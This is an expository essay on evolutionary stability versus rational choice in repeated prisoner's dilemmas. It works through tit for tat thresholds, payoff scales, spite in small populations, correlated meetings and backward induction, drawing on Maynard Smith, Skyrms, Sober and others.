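# Evolutionary stability and rational choice in repeated games: must scores stand for reproduction?

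## Background: repeated games, equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Its founders designed it for economic behaviour, to work out which strategy a player should choose given what she wants and what she expects of the others. In the 1970s biologists adopted the same tables of payoffs but no longer assumed that players choose their strategies. They imagined a population of animals, each born with a strategy, and asked which strategies would become common if high scorers left more offspring. Economists have since used the biologists' version to study workers, traders and firms, and computer scientists use it to study programs that have to learn to cooperate.

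Much of the theory of repeated games, where the same parties meet again and again, comes from models in which strategies that score higher become more common. But when volunteers play for money in a laboratory or firms fight a price war, winning does not cause the winner to reproduce. If a player only wants points, why should it matter whether points produce offspring?

### What a score can stand for

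If we know only that a player ended a game with 30 points, we still have three separate questions to answer: what she wants, what the points measure and what they cause.

A player may want a large total, a larger total than her opponent's, or an equal split. Wanting points doesn't make her selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who rationally pursue any goals individually may all have less success than if they had not pursued them that way. For example, two charities can harm each other's fundraising as much as two shops can harm each other's trade.

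A correct model can seem absurd if its payoffs are misinterpreted. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The animal that holds out longer wins something worth v, and both incur losses that grow with the length of the contest. In the stable population he derived, the average net gain is zero. If v were the energy in a piece of food, the animals would use up all the energy from their food in contests, and the population could not survive. He instead interpreted v as the energy the loser must use to find a similar piece of food, which resolves the problem.

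Models also differ in what payoffs affect. In *Density games* (2013), as in most biological work, the payoff determines how fast an individual reproduces. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, surveyed the same kind of model for economists, with profits or utilities as payoffs. He wrote that successful behaviour becomes more common because market forces weed out the unsuccessful and because agents imitate what has worked for others. Points may also have no effect on how common a strategy becomes, as when nobody reads the totals.

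Applying game theory to human conflicts raises the problem of comparing money with injury or death on a single scale of utility, the number economists use to represent an agent's preferences, including those between gambles. Maynard Smith argued that natural selection supplies this scale for animals, because every outcome of a contest adds to or takes from an animal's fitness, its expected number of offspring. He called this equivalence between utility and fitness the main justification for applying game theory to animal contests. It allows a biologist to interpret the utilities in a payoff table as fitness, but it gives no reason to think that a person who prefers more points to fewer is maximising her number of descendants.

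### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects scores 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would gain by switching together.

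Playing more rounds does not make cooperation rational if the players know which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) explain why in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so rational players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore replace the known end with a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. At 0.9, a match lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average, and players never know that the current round is the last.

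Repetition lets players retaliate against defection in later rounds. The folk theorem, which García and van Veelen cite from a 1986 paper by Fudenberg and Maskin, states that if the continuation probability is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the mutual-defection payoff can arise in some equilibrium. The possible outcomes include steady cooperation, steady defection and many in between.

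A player who knows that everyone is rational therefore still does not know what to do. Mailath traced this problem to the two assumptions behind Nash equilibrium, that every player maximises and that every player's expectations about the others are correct. He considered four possible sources of correct expectations: talk before the game, a theory of play that everybody already knows, obvious conventions, and learning from experience. He judged learning the least problematic.

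John Nash had offered something similar in a passage of his 1950 thesis that the forum essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* reprints. He imagined a large population of participants for each role in the game. They need not understand the game's structure or do any complex reasoning. They only gather evidence about which strategies do well, and the equilibrium describes the average behaviour that each population settles into. This account of equilibrium in populations does not involve reproduction.

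### Stability against rare newcomers

Nash's condition is too weak for a biologist, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows. In the game described there, each player gets 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise. Everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who alone switches to A still gets 1. But once the population has two A-players, they can meet and get 2 each. A's average payoff is then higher than the population's, so A spreads until B is gone.

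Maynard Smith and George Price published a stricter test in 1973. (Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea and, in a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* preserve, regretted that Price was "better at having ideas than at publishing them".) Write E(X, Y) for the score that strategy X earns against strategy Y. A strategy I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J one of these holds:

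- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

In words, I does better against I than J does, or else the two do equally well against I, and I then does better against J than J does against itself. Maynard Smith's derivation shows where the extra clause comes from. Let a small fraction ε of the population play J and the rest play I, and let individuals meet at random. Their average scores are

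I: (1 − ε) E(I, I) + ε E(I, J)

J: (1 − ε) E(J, I) + ε E(J, J)

When ε is tiny the first terms decide the matter. If they tie, the second terms decide it, however small ε may be.

Nash's definition does not use the last of those quantities, E(J, J), which is the score J earns against itself. A player considering a switch to J holds her opponent's strategy fixed at I, so J never meets J. E(J, J) matters only if more than one individual can adopt J, such as several offspring of one mutant or several imitators of one experimenter. In the game with A and B, a single player still has some reason to prefer A, because it never scores less than B and might score more, depending on what her opponent does. That reasoning does not involve a second copy of herself. This difference between a single player's choice and the spread of a strategy through a population underlies much of the dispute that began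 in 2012 over "extortion" strategies, which can exploit a single opponent but are not a stable outcome of evolution.

The extra clause matters in ordinary cases as well as odd ones. Mailath describes a market in which pairs of traders bargain over gains worth 4. A bold trader takes 3 from a cautious one and leaves 1, two cautious traders get 2 each, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. The population comes to rest when half the traders are bold. Both kinds then average 1.5, so every strategy ties against this population, and the Nash condition alone would not stop it from drifting away from this mix. The mix is stable because, if bold traders become more common, they meet one another more often and earn less than the cautious ones.

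Some games have no ESS. Examples are rock-paper-scissors and, if players may use any strategy, the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An ESS is a test that a strategy passes or fails, and passing it leaves open how the population moves. For that, biologists use the replicator equation, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, still describe as the most widely used equation in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it in a few lines. Let x be a strategy's share of the population, f its average payoff against that population, and m the average payoff of everybody. In the next generation the share is x·f/m, so it has changed by x(f − m)/m. For small steps this becomes a smooth rate of change. Dropping the division by m affects the speed and leaves the direction alone, which gives the usual form:

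dx/dt = x(f − m)

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its share times the gap between its payoff and the population average. The encyclopedia deliberately leaves open whether this change is biological or cultural, noting that the distinction makes little difference at this level of abstraction. The equation does require a very large population whose members repeatedly meet at random. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (2025) attributes the same assumption to the ESS.

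In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equation and rational choice both lead to defection. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors are ahead by 1 + x in every possible mixture, so the share of cooperators shrinks towards zero.

### Tit for tat against constant defection

When a game is repeated, the outcome can depend on the starting mix of strategies. An example with two strategies shows this. Tit for tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, while constant defection defects in every round. If the probability of continuing after each round is 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected total scores follow from that.

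Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 3 = 30 points each. Two defectors earn 10 × 1 = 10 each. When tit for tat meets a defector, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, for a total of 9. The defector gets 5 in the first round and the same nine points after that, for a total of 14.

| Expected total | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
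|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Tit for tat and constant defection are both equilibria. Switching to constant defection against a tit-for-tat player lowers the expected score from 30 to 14, and switching to tit for tat against a defector lowers it from 10 to 9. Subtler departures from tit for tat also fail. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5, then 0 while the other player retaliates, and then full cooperation if the match lasts that long, for an expected total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Defecting in every other round gives about 26.3. Unconditional cooperation, however, gives exactly 30, and because of ties like this the full repeated game has no ESS.

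Now let a share x of a large population play tit for tat while the rest defect. The average totals are

Tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

Constant defection: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit for tat is ahead when 17x > 1, so its share must be above 1/17, or just under 6 per cent. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1), which is negative below the threshold and positive above it. At a share of 5 per cent, tit for tat averages 10.05 against the defectors' 10.2, and it dies out. At 10 per cent it averages 11.1 against 10.4, and it grows until the defectors are gone. As Maynard Smith noted of games with more than one stable strategy, the starting mixture determines which one the population reaches.

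The threshold is low because tit for tat loses only one point against a defector but gains sixteen against another tit for tat player. If a match lasts n rounds on average, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(2n − 3). At a continuation probability of 0.99, n is 100 and the threshold is 1/197. At 0.5, n is 2 and the threshold is 1, so tit for tat never gets ahead.

So far 1/17 has been a share of a population, and this reading assumes almost nothing about the individuals. A tit-for-tat player reacts to her opponent within a match, but no player has to know that the population is changing, let alone foresee how. Mailath calls the agents in such models naive because they do not consider that their own conduct may affect how others play later, or that everybody else is adjusting too. But the points must cause strategies that score above average to become more common, through births,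 imitation or some other process, or x will not change.

The same fraction can describe one player's belief about one opponent. Suppose she is sure that the other player uses one of these two strategies but not sure which, and assigns probability x to tit for tat. Her expected totals are the same two lines as above, so she should play tit for tat if x is more than 1/17 and defect if it is less. Economists who study repeated games use the threshold this way. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) takes the term "basin of attraction" from the population models and treats the basin of constant defection as the set of beliefs at which an agent would prefer to defect unconditionally rather than attempt conditional cooperation. Mailath does a similar calculation for a worker called Bruce, who gets 5 from high effort if all his colleagues work hard, 0 from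 high effort if any of them slacks, and 3 from low effort in any case. Bruce works hard as long as he thinks the probability that any colleague slacks is no more than 0.4.

On this reading, the points must be what the player wants, and her utility must rise linearly with their expected total. If she minds losing a point to a defector more than the scores imply, she will want better odds than 1 in 17 of meeting tit for tat before she plays it herself. But the strategies don't have to reproduce. A player who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her opponent plays tit for tat expects 11.1 points from playing it and 10.4 from defecting, so she does better to play it whether or not anyone ever copies her. She does need a reason to believe the 10 per cent figure, and one of the more obvious ways to get one is to observe which strategies have spread among the people she might meet.

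## Conceptual arguments: what the numbers measure and when selection agrees with deliberation

The 1/17 threshold can be read as a player's belief or as a share of a population. A player weighing her own options needs a scale only for herself, but if points determine which strategies spread, everybody's points must be in the same unit. That requirement is awkward for economists and philosophers who apply the biologists' models to people. Even with a common unit, natural selection may not produce what a rational player who wanted offspring would choose.

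### How much of a number a theory uses

Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019), in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, approach fitness through the theory of measurement. Their first example is temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius are interval scales, meaning that people chose both the zero and the size of a degree, so only comparisons between differences are meaningful. A day at 30 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as a day at 15, since the same temperatures in Celsius are about −1 and −9.5. Length is a ratio scale because it has a natural zero and people chose only the unit.

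Utility is measured on an interval scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, constructed it from choices between gambles. If a player is equally happy with 3 points for certain or an even chance of 5 or 1, her utility for 3 points lies halfway between her utilities for 5 and for 1. Enough consistent choices fix the relative spacing of her utilities, but the zero and the unit can be chosen freely.

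Ranking the outcomes would not be enough, because the spacing between scores affects equilibria in which players randomise or a population is mixed. In Mailath's market of bold and cautious traders, a bold trader took 3 from a cautious one, and the market settled with half the traders bold. If the bold trader took 10 instead, the ranking would stay the same, but the market would settle with eight-ninths of them bold.

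Nash equilibrium depends only on the relative spacing of each player's own utilities, so we don't need to know whether a point means more to one player than to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can multiply one player's utilities by ten, so that her 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 30, 0, 50 and 10, and leave the other player's unchanged. Each player still gains by defecting, whatever the other does. The same is true if we also add 100 to all of hers.

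### Multiplying one type's points by ten

Now let the points determine how many copies each type leaves. Suppose that a careless clerk records cooperators' winnings in dimes and defectors' winnings in dollars, and that the next generation follows the clerk's figures. A cooperator who meets another cooperator now has 30 on record rather than 3, while the defectors' 5 and 1 stay as they were. If a share x of the population cooperates, the averages are

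Cooperators: 30x

Defectors: 1 + 4x

Cooperators are ahead when x is above 1/26, or just under 4 per cent. If everybody's winnings had been in dollars, cooperators would have died out from any starting mix.

Multiplying the payoffs by ten did not affect the rational player's decision because she can choose either row of the payoff table, and a change of unit affects both rows equally. In a population, each type has only one row, so changing the unit for one type changes the comparison between types that selection depends on.

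Cooperators may in fact raise ten times as many young from the same food, in which case the factor of ten is not a clerical error, the second pair of averages is right, and cooperation spreads even when cooperators start out rare. A biologist has to find out whether this is so, but a game theorist working out two players' equilibrium has no corresponding fact about their utilities to find out.

Under selection too, some changes to the payoff table leave the population's path the same. Huttegger and colleagues show that multiplying every type's fitness by the same positive number changes only the speed at which a population follows its path under the replicator equation. Adding the same number to every payoff affects neither the path nor the speed, because it changes each strategy's payoff and the population average by the same amount.

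In fact the number need only be the same within a column of the table, that is, for everybody who meets a given opponent. Take the expected totals for tit for tat and constant defection, and subtract 14 from the first column and 9 from the second:

| Rescaled total | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 16 | 0 |
| Constant defection | 0 | 1 |

Tit for tat now averages 16x and constant defection 1 − x, so tit for tat is ahead when 17x > 1, as before. The equilibria are also the same, because a player choosing between rows compares numbers within a column.

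But the change does affect how well off the players are. If we subtract 25 from the original first column and leave the second alone, each player earns 5 in a population of tit-for-tat players and 10 in a population of defectors. Tit for tat still takes over from any share above 1/17, and everybody ends up poorer than in a population of defectors. We can't tell from the replicator equation or the Nash condition which population is better off.

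Adding a constant to every payoff can change the direction of selection if we keep the division by average fitness, which the usual form of the replicator equation drops. Huttegger and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players get 1 each if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. Normally the population moves towards whichever choice is already more common. If we subtract 1.25 from every payoff, average fitness is negative in every possible mixture, so dividing by it reverses every movement and the population moves towards an even split. Subtracting 0.75 reverses the direction only when between about 15 and 85 per cent of the population make the first choice. A negative number of offspring makes no sense. Once the model counts offspring, we can no longer choose where to put zero, and fitness is measured on a ratio scale.

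Only competitors need to have their fitness measured in a common unit. In a model with separate populations of buyers and sellers, buyers compete with buyers and sellers with sellers. Multiplying the sellers' fitness by ten doesn't move any resting point, but it makes the sellers adapt ten times as fast relative to the buyers, which can change which resting point the populations reach from a given starting mix.

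### Whose payoffs can we compare?

Biologists can compare animals' payoffs in a common unit, the number of offspring. Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of science, doubts that social scientists have an equally good unit. In *Evolutionary game theory, interpersonal comparisons and natural selection* (2011), he points out that strategies in society often spread without their bearers reproducing. For example, a shop's pricing policy may spread because other shops adopt it. He argues that these ways of spreading imply that we can compare one person's payoff with another's. If the payoffs are utilities, this is a comparison that utility theory does not require.

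He thinks we can avoid the comparison by reinterpreting both replication and selection, but the model then no longer describes anything like natural selection. Social scientists who want an explanation by natural selection must therefore either make sense of comparisons between people or give up that kind of explanation.

One reply is to choose payoffs that everybody can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests money, slices of cake or land, which people always want more of and which can be meaningfully compared between people. It concedes that this severely limits the problems a model can address. For example, a worker can see that a colleague who works weekends earns more, but not whether he is happier. If she copies him because of his pay, she may get less of what she wants even though she earns more.

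For games with a scoreboard, though, this reply is good enough. Ten points are more than nine whoever holds them, so we can compare players' scores without comparing how they feel. The modeller still has to show that high scores cause copying.

Another reply is that members of one species have similar brains, so their utilities may be similar enough to compare. This reply is weaker, because people learn much of what they want from their culture. A third possibility is that each person compares only her own results over time and drops strategies that have served her badly, which requires no comparison between people. This no longer explains behavior by natural selection, but that seems to matter little to someone who only wants to know how people will play.

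In a 2001 essay on the "evolutionary turn" in game theory, the economist Robert Sugden argued that economists had taken over the biologists' mathematics but kept their own habit of deriving results from assumptions, with too little evidence about how people learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a similar objection. A modeller can produce nearly any result by adjusting the starting mix of strategies and the rule by which it changes. If she has to collect evidence to justify those choices, the evidence alone may explain the result. And we learn little from a model that shows how fairness or cooperation could arise, if we already know that it did.

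The best answer to the charge of irrelevance is that a model can exclude some histories and identify the facts that matter. In the case of tit for tat, explaining how cooperation became common requires knowing whether the early share of conditional cooperators was above the threshold, how long relationships lasted, and whether the strategies that spread were those of people with higher scores. Sugden is still right that the mathematics can't replace the evidence.

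Potochnik (2012), in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, argues that the contrast between people who choose and animals that evolve is overdrawn, because animals also adjust their behaviour within a lifetime. She discusses the biologist Joan Roughgarden's example of two birds that share a nest and can each guard it or forage. If one guards and the other forages, the guard gets 4 and the forager 2. If both guard, they get 1 each, and if both forage, they get nothing. Natural selection acting directly on this choice would end with one sex always guarding and the other always foraging. But birds that can signal or bargain could take turns and average 3 each. Selection would then have produced a capacity to negotiate, and the birds would divide the labour by negotiating.

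Potochnik also questions whether the payoffs of single games always add up to lifetime fitness. If they don't, a biologist can't assume that the points in a table represent offspring, and has to justify that interpretation much as an economist does.

### Luck and spite in small populations

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that a strategy scoring above the population average is certain to grow. In a population of a hundred, a higher-scoring strategy can die out by chance, and how often this happens depends on the scale of the points.

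A standard model, the Moran process, makes this precise. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. If a single mutant's fitness is k times everybody else's in a population of N, the chance that its descendants eventually take over is

(1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k^N)

Suppose that everybody starts with a fitness of 1, that each point adds 0.01, and that a mutant always scores 2 where the others score 1. Then k is 1.02/1.01, and in a population of a hundred the mutant takes over with probability 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant with no advantage. Multiplying everybody's points by ten raises k to 1.2/1.1 and the probability to 8.3 per cent.

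The scale of the points affects worse strategies even more. A mutant that scores 1 where the others score 2 has a 0.6 per cent chance of taking over when points are small, and about a 1 in 66,000 chance when they are ten times larger. The replicator equation gives the same path in both cases. Likewise, a rational player who prefers 2 points to 1 takes the 2 points whether a point is worth a cent or a dollar.

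In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer pointed out another effect of small numbers, which changes the direction of selection as well as its reliability. In a very large population, one mutant has almost no effect on the average score of the others. In a population of N, each of the others has a 1/(N − 1) chance of meeting the mutant, while the mutant never meets itself. A population playing I therefore resists a single mutant playing J if

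E(J, I) ≤ [(N − 2) E(I, I) + E(I, J)] / (N − 1)

The left side is the mutant's score and the right side is the average score of everyone else. A mutant can succeed by raising its own score or by lowering the others' average.

Tit for tat against constant defection shows how selection and deliberation can disagree. In a population of three, a lone defector expects 14 points and the two tit-for-tat players average (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5, so the defector loses ground. In a population of two, the defector expects 14 points and the tit-for-tat player 9. Defecting leaves her 16 points short of the 30 she could have had, but it lowers her only rival's score by 21. A player who wants points would never defect here, but selection in a population of two favours this behaviour, which biologists call spite.

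Populations of two are rare, but the effect also occurs in larger groups if all members compete with each other at once. Schaffer applied the idea to firms in 1989. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12.

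A firm that wants profit would keep producing 4. But if the less profitable firm goes out of business or copies the other, producing 5 is the better way to survive. Output keeps rising until each firm produces 6 and the price falls to zero, the cost of making the good. The same holds for twenty firms, because they all sell at the same price, and as long as that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. In this market, an analyst who models profit-seekers as if they were competing for survival will predict the wrong price.

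### Partners of one's own kind

Biologists often work out what an animal will do by asking what a rational animal that wanted offspring would choose. In a 1998 essay, the philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification and argued that it gives the wrong answer about cooperation.

If individuals meet at random, the heuristic works well for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because selection, like rational deliberation, favours the dominant choice, which scores more whatever the other player does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates every strictly dominated strategy if all the strategies are present at the start.

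Sober's objection concerns meetings that are not random. Suppose that with probability r an individual meets one of its own type outright, and that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If a share x cooperates, the average scores are

Cooperators: 3r + (1 − r)3x

Defectors: r + (1 − r)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 4(1 − r)x

Cooperators score higher than defectors on average when 3r − 1 > (1 − r)x. When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0 and they spread if r is more than 1/3. When nearly everybody cooperates, x is close to 1 and they resist defectors if r is more than 1/2. Between those two values of r, the types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one-third cooperators, and both types average 1.8.

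None of this makes cooperation the better reply to anybody. Cooperators come out ahead because they more often have cooperators as partners. A player who reasons by dominance therefore defects at every value of r, including values at which selection fills the population with cooperators. Sober concluded that imagining organisms as rational choosers misleads us here. (He had a separate argument about the repeated game.)

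The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already found a theory of choice that fits the biology. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argued that the right framework for correlated meetings is the one in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. In the older theory of Leonard Savage, an agent weights each possible outcome by the probability of the circumstances that produce it, and those probabilities are the same whatever she does. In Jeffrey's theory she uses the probability of the circumstances given that she performs the act. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, writes the two corresponding formulas for the fitness of a strategy B, adding up over every strategy A that a partner might play:

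Random meetings: sum of p(A) × E(B, A)

Correlated meetings: sum of p(A given B) × E(B, A)

At the resting point for r = 0.4, one-third of the population cooperates, but a cooperator has a 0.6 chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector only a 0.2 chance. With these conditional probabilities, cooperators average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. With the unconditional share of one-third, the first formula gives 1 for cooperators and about 2.3 for defectors, which wrongly implies that defection will spread.

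Skyrms used the second formula to derive Hamilton's rule, the best-known condition for the evolution of altruism, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Suppose that cooperating costs the cooperator c and gives the partner b, whatever the partner does. Cooperation spreads if

R × b > c

where R is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. In the assortment example R is simply r. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation spreads when r is more than 1/3, however common it already is. The standard dilemma has two thresholds because the cost of cooperating varies: it is 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator.

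Scales also cause trouble for a common shortcut in games between relatives, which adds the partner's payoff, multiplied by their relatedness, to each individual's own. Skyrms tests it on clones, who share all their genes. Suppose a defector gets 2 against a defector and 7 against a cooperator, while a cooperator gets 1 and 3. Clones meet only their own type, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation wins. The shortcut instead adds the whole of the partner's payoff, giving a defector 4 against a defector and 8 against a cooperator, and a cooperator 8 and 6. These payoffs wrongly suggest a stable mixture of the two types. The error comes from multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs, when the correct adjustment multiplies a measure of correlation by differences between payoffs.

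Kinship is only one source of correlation. Hamilton wrote that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because some gene affects where they like to live. Correlation also matters in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms studied a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Every exact division is a Nash equilibrium, so the Nash condition gives a player no reason to expect an equal split. Under the replicator equation with random meetings, the population reached equal division from about 62 per cent of starting points. In simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a correlation of 0.2 made equal division virtually certain.

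In 2011 Johannes Martens used Jeffrey's theory to defend the heuristic that Sober had attacked. He imagined a rational organism that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner. If it cooperates, its partner is more likely to be a cooperator, so it calculates with conditional probabilities and cooperates when cooperation would evolve. Martens argued that the heuristic then predicts correctly in every relevant setting where cooperation can evolve. Sober had partly anticipated this defense, noting that some decision theories reject dominance reasoning and that his conclusion might hold only if dominance was the right principle for rational deliberation.

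Martens's version predicts correctly because the imagined organism's expected utility is the formula for fitness under another name. A biologist who can fill in the conditional probabilities already knows which type will spread, so imagining a rational chooser is convenient but adds no information.

Philosophers disagree about whether a real player should reason this way. Evidential decision theorists, following Jeffrey, hold that she should count her choice as evidence about her partner's. Causal decision theorists hold that she should consider only what her choice causes, and so should defect. The case for cooperating is strongest if she and her partner are so alike that they will reason the same way and reach the same decision. It is weak if their choices are correlated only because of how someone paired the players, since she can then act against her type without her partner doing the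 same.

Suppose that r is 0.9 and that a cooperator can change her move after meeting her partner. Defecting doesn't change who her partner is, so she gains a point or two. But if she passes the habit of defecting on to her descendants, nine in ten of them will meet another defector.

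## Theorems on stability in repeated games

Cooperators who meet defectors as often as they meet each other need some other advantage. Repetition can provide one, because players can retaliate against defection in later rounds. How well this works depends on whether players know which round is the last and on which strategies are available.

### Backward induction, and how doubt stops it

If rational players know which round is the last, they defect in that round, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round, back to the first. Each step back requires a stronger assumption. In a ten-round game, wanting points is enough to make a player defect in round ten. To defect in round nine, she must also be sure that her opponent will defect in round ten whatever she does now, so she has to know that he is rational. To defect in round eight, she has to know that he knows that she is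 rational, and so on.

Theorists call these assumptions together common knowledge of rationality. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, cite Robert Aumann's proof that such players will follow the backward argument. They add that if a player's opponent cooperates in the first round, the argument gives her no firm basis for acting, since a rational opponent would have defected.

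In the twenty-round example in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, building a reputation is pointless because it won't matter in the last round. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other player can change this. Suppose a player in a ten-round game thinks that her opponent plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise defects throughout. She can play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against tit for tat and 9 against a defector. Defecting throughout earns 14 and 10. Starting with cooperation is better if

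32p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p)

which holds when p is more than 1/19.

A rational opponent who knows about her doubt has a reason not to defect throughout. If he defects in round one, she learns that he is not the tit-for-tat type, and they both defect for the rest of the match. If he plays as tit for tat would, she keeps cooperating and he earns 3 points a round. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, rational players therefore cooperate in nearly every round, although they want only points and no player copies another's strategy.

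The outcome depends on what the doubt is about. In the 1986 paper that contains the folk theorem, Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that other small doubts can produce almost any of the theorem's outcomes in a long game of known length.

### Selection in a game of known length

Selection can undo cooperation in the same order as backward induction, even if no player reasons about the others. The totals below are for strategies that stop cooperating after ten, nine or eight rounds of a ten-round game. Each strategy also defects for the rest of the match once its opponent has defected.

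| Total over ten rounds | Against ten | Against nine | Against eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates for ten | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Cooperates for nine | 32 | 28 | 25 |
| Cooperates for eight | 30 | 30 | 26 |

If everybody cooperates for ten rounds, a mutant that stops after nine scores 32 rather than 30 and spreads. A mutant that stops after eight has no advantage yet, because it gains by defecting in round nine but loses its opponent's cooperation in round ten. Once most of the population stops after nine, stopping after eight scores 30 against the majority's 28. Each replacement lowers the score of a uniform population by another 2 points, until everybody defects from the start and gets 10.

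Lindgren and Verendel followed this process numerically in a ten-round game, starting from a population that cooperated throughout. They added a small, constant supply of mutants to the replicator equation. Cooperation broke down in steps that resembled backward induction. It later returned for a while if the mutation rate was high enough, but not if the rate was low. They also proved that, for these strategies, the defecting population is stable if mutation is rare enough.

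A ten-round game has about 10^308 possible strategies by one count, so theorems about the full set matter more than any one simulation. John Nachbar proved that in two-round games all cooperation dies out under the replicator equation if the starting population is mixed, and Ross Cressman extended the result to games of any known length. *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Cressman, 1996) shows that, if scores add up over the rounds, the population converges to a Nash equilibrium that depends on the starting mix. Players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium of this game, so these populations can differ only in how their members would respond if somebody cooperated.

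Convergence can take a long time. In the simulations in Nachbar (1992), *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, defectors eventually drove cooperation to extinction by exploiting it, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Nachbar also attributed the success of cooperation in a famous simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod to its limited set of strategies. With those strategies, the game had a continuum of purely cooperative equilibria and no purely defecting equilibrium.

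A restriction of this kind is enough to make selection and deliberation give different results. In *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Sober (1992) asked when self-interest favours cooperation for both processes, and in his 1998 essay he argued that they can differ when the length of the game is known. A deliberating player can consider strategies nobody has ever used, whereas selection can act only on strategies that are present. For example, suppose every match lasts exactly ten rounds and the population contains only tit for tat and constant defection. The four totals are again 30, 9, 14 and 10, so tit for tat takes over from any starting share above 1/17. Rational players with common knowledge of their rationality would defect from the first round of the same game.

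This difference is hard to sustain if mutation can produce any strategy, because some player will eventually defect in round ten and gain by it. It is easier to sustain if the players cannot count rounds. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a program with too few internal states may be unable to detect the last round, and then constant defection may no longer be the only equilibrium.

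### Defectors who would answer an invitation

Even after cooperation has died out, selection and backward induction can again lead to different outcomes. Lindgren and Verendel added two kinds of strategy to their model. Followers defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated in that round. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds whatever happens, in case the opponent is a Follower.

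In a population of defectors, Followers never get a chance to cooperate and so score the same as everybody else, which means their share can grow without selection favouring them. Suppose Followers are willing to cooperate to the end and a Convincer defects against them only in round ten. In the standard ten-round game, the Convincer gets 0 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 against a Follower, but only 8 against a constant defector. Defectors and Followers get 10 in every game among themselves. The Convincer therefore does better than both once Followers make up more than 2/21 of the population, or just under 10 per cent.

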